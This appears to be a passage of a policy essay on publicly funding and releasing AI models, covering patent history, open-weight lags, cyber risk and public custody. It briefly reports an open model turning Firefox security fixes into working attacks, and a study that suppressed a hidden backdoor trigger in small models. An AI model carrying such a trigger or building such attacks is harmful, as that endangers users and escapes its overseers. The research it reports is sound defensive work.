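An earlier episode shows how slowly open patents can spread knowledge. In November 1918 Congress confiscated all US patents owned by wartime enemies, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms took licences with almost 7,000 in which they did not. Licensing increased patenting by American inventors by about 20 percent. Patenting by French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such increase.

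The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out know-how. In a 1923 court case, a chemist trained at Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF had withheld essential information from its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Patents that the chemical company Du Pont had licensed itself had about four times as much effect on its later patenting as those licensed by other firms, which suggests that it learned by making the products. Users can run a downloaded AI model the same day, but without the training recipe they may take much longer to learn how to build a better one.

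Baten, Bianchi and Moser, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, find that after losing control of their American patents, German inventors applied for 28 percent more German patents in the affected fields, or 17 percent more counting only high-quality patents. The increase was largest where there had been little competition. This suggests that opening inventions need not discourage inventors, but Germans could reasonably see the confiscation as a consequence of losing a war. A laboratory that expected a government to take every advance might react differently.

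Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used court rulings to study patents in many industries. The US appeals court for patent cases randomly assigns three judges to each case, and individual judges vote to invalidate patents at rates ranging from 24 to 76 percent. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on which judges are assigned, which lets researchers separate the effect of invalidation from the quality of the invention. Across 1,357 rulings, invalidation raised later citations by about 50 percent.

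Invalidation increased citations for computing and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not for drugs, chemicals or machinery. The whole effect came from small firms building on patents that large firms had owned. AI most resembles the fields where invalidation increased citations. But the 50 percent average is probably too high for a typical patent, because appeals courts hear disputes over unusually valuable ones.

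Galasso and Schankerman also explain why opening an invention does not always lead to more improvements. Suppose an improvement costs $80 million to develop and is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $150 million. Two firms could develop it, and both know its value, but the owner of the original patent does not. If both firms invest, each has an even chance of getting the new patent, so each expects to lose money.

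In the model, the owner of an invention can license just one firm to improve it, which avoids wasteful competition. A firm would always accept a $20 million fee, but the owner expects to earn more by asking for $70 million, which a firm will pay only if the improvement is worth $150 million. The improvement then happens half the time. If the original invention is free, each firm may hold back for fear that the other will invest, but at least one still goes ahead 82 percent of the time. If the owner knew the improvement's value, it could set a fee the firm would accept, and the improvement would always happen. Opening an invention therefore helps most when owners and improvers have trouble agreeing on terms.

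### What free models have already changed

Some AI companies already publish model weights without being paid to, which partly tests open release. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, tracks how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a closed model achieving a score and an open model reaching it. Britain's AI Security Institute has also estimated the gap in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

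| Source | Date | What it compares | How far behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |
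| Raschka | December 2026 | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |

If an open model of similar ability will arrive in three or four months anyway, a government that buys and releases a closed one gives the public access only that much sooner. The benefit would be larger if companies stopped publishing their weights. By August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested it might charge for access to future ones. The gap between closed and open models could also widen if laboratories found a way to prevent distillation.

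The largest open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to a Chinese news report (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Even the compressed version would need the memory of 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, or eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each. If a server with eight of these chips costs $500,000, a university or a hospital group could afford one, but a household could not. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

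Most users will therefore pay someone else to run the model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens at the October launch, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $4 instead of $8. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, so closed models can be cheap too, though competition from open models may be one reason they are.

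Use of open models has also grown a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. The figures are five months apart and count tokens rather than money, so they do not give market shares. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion, so customers were adopting open models without abandoning the most successful closed ones.

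Even among open models, a few rich companies dominate. Tan and colleagues point out that well-funded private companies trained all the strongest ones. In May 2025 users were downloading one of Meta's small Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with 29,000 times for a similar model from the non-profit OLMo project. Open release has so far spread the ability to adapt models more than the ability to train new ones. Developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

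Closed laboratories add to this imbalance by using customers' data to improve their models. When many companies host the same open model, each sees only a small part of its use, and the developer may see none. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for the models, shared computing, further training and the collection of such data. They acknowledge that Meta and other companies that release models would also profit if the public paid to run them.

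### When a capability is dangerous

Openness lets a hospital adapt a model, but it also lets a criminal remove the model's safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before most users receive the update, which leaves those users exposed in the meantime.

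The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. If open models trail closed ones by six months in cyber capabilities, software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything as good. A government that bought a frontier model and released it at once would remove that head start.

Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy is also dangerous. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories include OpenAI, Google and the chip company Nvidia, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It adds that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Many signatories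 sell chips, hosting or applications and would benefit from free models, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit open models unless there is good evidence of a serious risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It warns that workers and small businesses could otherwise have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. The article also said, in August 2025, that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. The Firefox result now makes that claim hard to defend for cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skills.

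Delaying the release of a purchased model would reduce the benefits along with the danger. If the government holds the model for six months, other open models will probably have similar cyber capabilities by then, so release adds little danger. They will also have had similar general abilities for two or three months, so release adds little access either. The government could make better use of the delay by giving software maintainers the model first. It could also publish a method that makes training or running models cheaper while keeping the weights closed. A cheaper training method could still help someone build a dangerous model, but only if they had the computing power.

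A government could also release a much smaller version. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and on the original's answers. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters as the original, or 14 to 140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. If the cost rose in proportion to size, an analog of 14 to 140 billion parameters would cost about $160,000 to $1.6 million, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

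Outsiders could study the small model and apply what they learned to the large one. In one experiment the proposal cites, researchers found an adjustment that stopped a hidden trigger from producing harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters. After they transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger worked less than 5 percent of the time, down from almost 100 percent. The result is promising, but it is not strong evidence that the method would work on a frontier model, which may be a thousand times larger. The proposal would also leave the laboratory in control of the full model. It is best as an addition to public custody, because independent researchers could check some of what officials said about a model that the officials kept closed.

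### Putting one government in charge

Public custody avoids the dangers of open release but gives officials sole control of the advance. Francis (2026), who heads an AI company serving police forces, argues that the United States should move toward a system in which the government pays for training and keeps the full capabilities for itself and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions. Like Dean Ball, Francis fears that free models will discourage investment in American laboratories, because companies hosting free models avoid training costs, which can be over half of a leading laboratory's computing costs. In August 2026 Anthropic was already restricting Mythos, its most capable model, to the government and selected cybersecurity customers.

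Under this plan, citizens could no longer see for themselves what the best AI could do. Holding a model would not guarantee the government exclusive control. A week after Anthropic's Fable returned to the market following a US government restriction, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored about as well on benchmarks. A government that kept a model closed would still have to prepare for foreign copies, and its citizens might have to rely on them for open access.

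The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against a state project in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. Advanced AI could automate policing, propaganda and military work, which might help leaders seize power. Bostrom would prefer private companies with shareholders worldwide, under government safety rules and with strong protection against nationalisation.

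Bostrom also compares how evenly the two arrangements would divide ownership, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For global ownership of company shares it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so private ownership is slightly more equal on this measure, though both are extremely unequal. The comparison is a poor guide to control, because founders can keep most of the votes, as Anthropic's have on general matters. It also leaves out access, because foreigners could use a national project's models if it released them, even if they owned none of the project.

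A single public owner would also weaken competition. If one agency held every frontier advance, officials could not compare its progress with a rival's, and an engineer who disagreed with its research plan could not pursue another elsewhere. Tan and colleagues answer worries about public inefficiency by pointing to the internet, satellite navigation and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that public bodies can develop excellent technology, but not that they would share it fairly if it gave them power over their opponents. Tan and colleagues suggest that several national bodies, each run as a public utility, work together, which would at least avoid a single owner. The British government shared Power Jets' research with selected manufacturers after buying the company, so public ownership need not exclude private firms entirely.

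The government would be the laboratories' customer as well as their regulator, and the Bell case shows how those roles can conflict. The Justice Department originally wanted to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell and split it into three competing companies. But the military relied on Bell for research and to run a nuclear weapons laboratory. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and Bell offered to license its patents.

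A congressional committee later blamed the military's lobbying and the attorney general's lack of determination for leaving Bell intact, although one of the officials responsible said that confining Bell to a regulated industry was enough. The government opened the patents but left the telephone equipment market closed. A government that depended on one AI laboratory for military work might likewise publish some of the laboratory's advances while protecting its market position. To reduce this risk, a law could give purchasing and safety approval to separate agencies. It could also require the government to release or license each advance after a fixed period unless the legislature voted to keep it closed.

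### How exclusive rewards can end in one dominant firm

Keeping AI in private hands does not guarantee competition either. In Hopenhayn and Mitchell's model, a government rewards two equally capable firms with periods as the exclusive seller, and eventually promises almost all of that time to one of them.

At an interest rate of 10 percent, the right to earn $1 a year forever is worth $10 today, so the government has the equivalent of ten years of exclusivity to give away. Suppose that it promises a firm d of those years and that an improvement of size x costs x²/2 to develop. The firm will choose an improvement of size d. Society benefits from the improvement forever, so the improvement is worth 10d and the net gain is 10d − d²/2. The table shows the gain if each firm has one idea.

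| Years promised to A | Years promised to B | Net gain from A's idea | Net gain from B's idea | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 8 | 2 | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

An equal division is best here, but not when the firms keep having new ideas. If A is the exclusive seller in year six, its profit that year reflects every improvement it has made by then. The promise of exclusivity in year six therefore encourages all of A's work in the first five years, while exclusivity in year one rewards only what A has already done. Because the government gets more research by postponing A's reward, a run of successes leaves A with a claim to most of the remaining time, and eventually to almost all of it, so B's ideas go nearly unused. The firm that ends up dominant may simply have had more ideas early on.

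Hopenhayn and Mitchell also consider a policy under which a competitor's success always ends the leader's exclusive rights. Even then, the chance that a competitor will replace the leader keeps falling with each success. The model leaves out the harm from monopoly prices and the entry of new firms, so it is not a forecast for AI. It is most relevant if a government rewards laboratories with exclusive licences or contracts instead of money.

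Paying the firms in cash removes this conflict between them. In the example, if the government could measure improvements, it could pay $10 per unit of improvement and release the results. Both firms would choose improvements of size 10, and the total gain would be 100 instead of 75, before counting the cost of raising taxes.

Even with perfect measurement, cash could lead to one dominant laboratory. The laboratory that won the first few payments could use them to buy more chips and hire its competitors' best engineers, which would help it win later payments. Chips and engineers are scarce, unlike the ideas in the model, which arrive at the same rate for both firms. The government could limit how much any one laboratory receives or reserve part of the money for others, as the donors did with the pneumococcal vaccine. But it would then sometimes pay more for a weaker result to keep a second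 laboratory in the market.
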